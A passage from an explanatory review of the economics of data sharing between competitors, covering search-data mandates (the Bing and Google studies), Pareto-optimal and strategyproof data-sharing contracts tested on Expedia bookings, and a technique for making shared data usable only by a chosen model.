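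The data also moves only when users ask. Krämer and Shekhar draw the same distinction for other laws that let people take their data elsewhere, which give a recipient the records of whoever made a request, while a sharing mandate gives it a representative set. In the forecasting model, one car's record hardly improves an insurer's estimate of how often a part fails. The insurer needs records from many drivers, and careful drivers may be the keenest to send theirs, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

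### Whether competitors gain from shared data

The best evidence on mandatory data sharing comes from web search. Using Bing's internal search logs, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's click records would raise the share of Bing's results that people click by only 1.3 percentage points, to 24.8%. They then simulated this and other policies using a model of search engine choice fitted to their field experiment.

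| Policy | Change in Bing's market share | Change in benefit to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Give Bing Google's search and click data | Little or none | Little or none |
| Ask Chrome users to choose a search engine | +1.3 points | A modest gain |
| Make Bing the default on all browsers | +39 points | −$73 |
| Make Bing the default, then ask users to choose | +15 points | About zero |

Many people stay with Google because they have never tried Bing for long. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept it afterwards when they could choose freely. Improving a rival's results won't attract people who never use it, so a data-sharing mandate might work better alongside a policy that gets people to try other search engines.

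Smaller firms could gain more from data sharing than the small estimate for Bing suggests. Allcott and colleagues find that the click-through rate rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. Bing already has about 11% of the searches in their model, so adding Google's records would multiply its data by about nine. If that adds 1.3 points, a tenfold increase adds roughly 1.4. On the same curve, a search engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would start with a click-through rate near 21% and gain about 4 points from receiving all the data. This calculation extends an already speculative curve well beyond what they measured. Still, the result is consistent with the forecasting model, in which a newcomer gains more than an established competitor.

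Users might also care more about quality than the main estimate implies, since the test that reversed the order of Bing's results is consistent with a fall of up to 9 points in Bing's market share.

Open banking had clearer effects. Apps gained downloads and revenue when they could use banks' records, probably because a budgeting app can't do much without a customer's transactions, whereas Bing can answer most searches without Google's logs. Compulsory sharing is therefore likely to help most where a product can't work without the data.

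### Contracts between competitors

Firms might share data without being ordered to if a contract could protect them from losing customers. In the model in *Selling Data to a Competitor* (2023), sharing all consumer data harms the firms, but sharing data about only some consumers can raise both firms' profits. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020), competing retailers gain by pooling data about customers whose tastes none of them can predict alone. When they also face a dominant company, the best scheme has each retailer give up some of its advantage with one group of customers in return for a stronger position with another.

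In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) design a contract for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions. A firm's success rate is the probability that a customer accepts its recommendation, and it rises with the firm's data. In the simplest case, customers choose among firms in proportion to their success rates. A firm's profit is its market share times its success rate. Full sharing gives the highest total profit, but it makes all firms equally good, so the largest firm may earn less than it would without sharing.

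The contract gives the largest firm everybody's data. Each of the others receives just enough to keep its success rate in the same proportion to the largest firm's as before:

new success rate = success rate with all data × (own old rate ÷ largest firm's old rate)

Market shares therefore stay the same, and every firm's profit rises by the same percentage. Two hypothetical firms each have a success rate of n/(n + 1,000) with n records.

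| Records held by each firm | Arrangement | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 | Share everything | −21% | +155% |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | The contract | +1% | +1% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | Share everything | +2.5% | +18% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | The contract | +6% | +6% |

When the firms are very unequal in size, the contract does almost nothing. The larger firm gets all 1,000 of the smaller firm's records, and the smaller gets about 20 of the larger firm's 9,000. When they are closer in size, the smaller firm gets about 1,600 of the larger firm's 6,000 records.

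The contract is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other arrangement could make one firm better off without making another worse off. If each extra record adds less to the success rate than the one before, the contract is also strategyproof, meaning that no firm gains by understating its data. A firm that hid records would worsen its competitors' predictions, but it would also receive fewer records, since its allotment depends on what it declares.

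The researchers tested the contract on bookings from the travel site Expedia. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten hypothetical firms, each of which had to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from. Profits rose by between 8% and 68%. The gains were largest when the firms were of similar size and when only the program's first guess counted. They were smallest when any of its top five guesses counted. Tsoy and Konstantinov's *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023) also found larger gains on harder tasks, in a model where firms compete on price or quantity. Both results fit the forecasting model, in which pooling helps most when firms still have a lot to learn.

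Returns to data in the test did not always diminish, so the guarantee of honesty did not strictly hold. But one firm could gain at most 0.04% of its profit by hiding records, and when two firms did so, no firm gained more than 1.4%. The contract can't stop a firm from supplying worthless records, though, and it relies on a trusted party to pool the data. The imaginary firms' records all came from one website, so their customers were as alike as possible. Competitors with different kinds of customers would gain less from pooling.

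The contract and a mandate also address different problems. The contract persuades firms to share by ensuring that no member gains customers from another, whereas the European Commission wants Google's data to help other search engines win customers. If two firms hold 9,000 and 1,000 records, the smaller firm's customers would accept about 51% of its recommendations under the contract and 91% under full sharing. A competition authority would have good reason to examine an agreement that fixes its members' relative market shares, even though every firm's predictions improve.

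*Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) proposes a way to control who can use shared data. The owner trains a "key" model on its records, then builds a much smaller set of artificial records and adjusts them until they suit that model unusually well. A partner with the right model can learn from the artificial records, but a company with a different model learns little.

In one of the tests on five datasets, error rose by more than 80% for models the owner hadn't chosen. In another, artificial records amounting to 1% of the original volume gave predictions as accurate as the original records did. An attacker trying to work out whose records the owner had used did only slightly better than guessing.

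The method makes data excludable by technology, like the encrypted log of a car's journeys, because companies need the right model to use the artificial records. It doesn't make the data rival, despite the paper's title, because any number of companies with that model could use the same records at once. The method might make a hospital more willing to share data, because a partner couldn't profitably resell the records.

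But the protection also removes much of the reason to share. Adding outside data to the artificial records raised prediction errors by up to 32%. The paper presents this as a success, since it stops outsiders from combining the records with their own. It would also stop ten hospitals from pooling artificial records of a rare cancer that each has seen only a few times.
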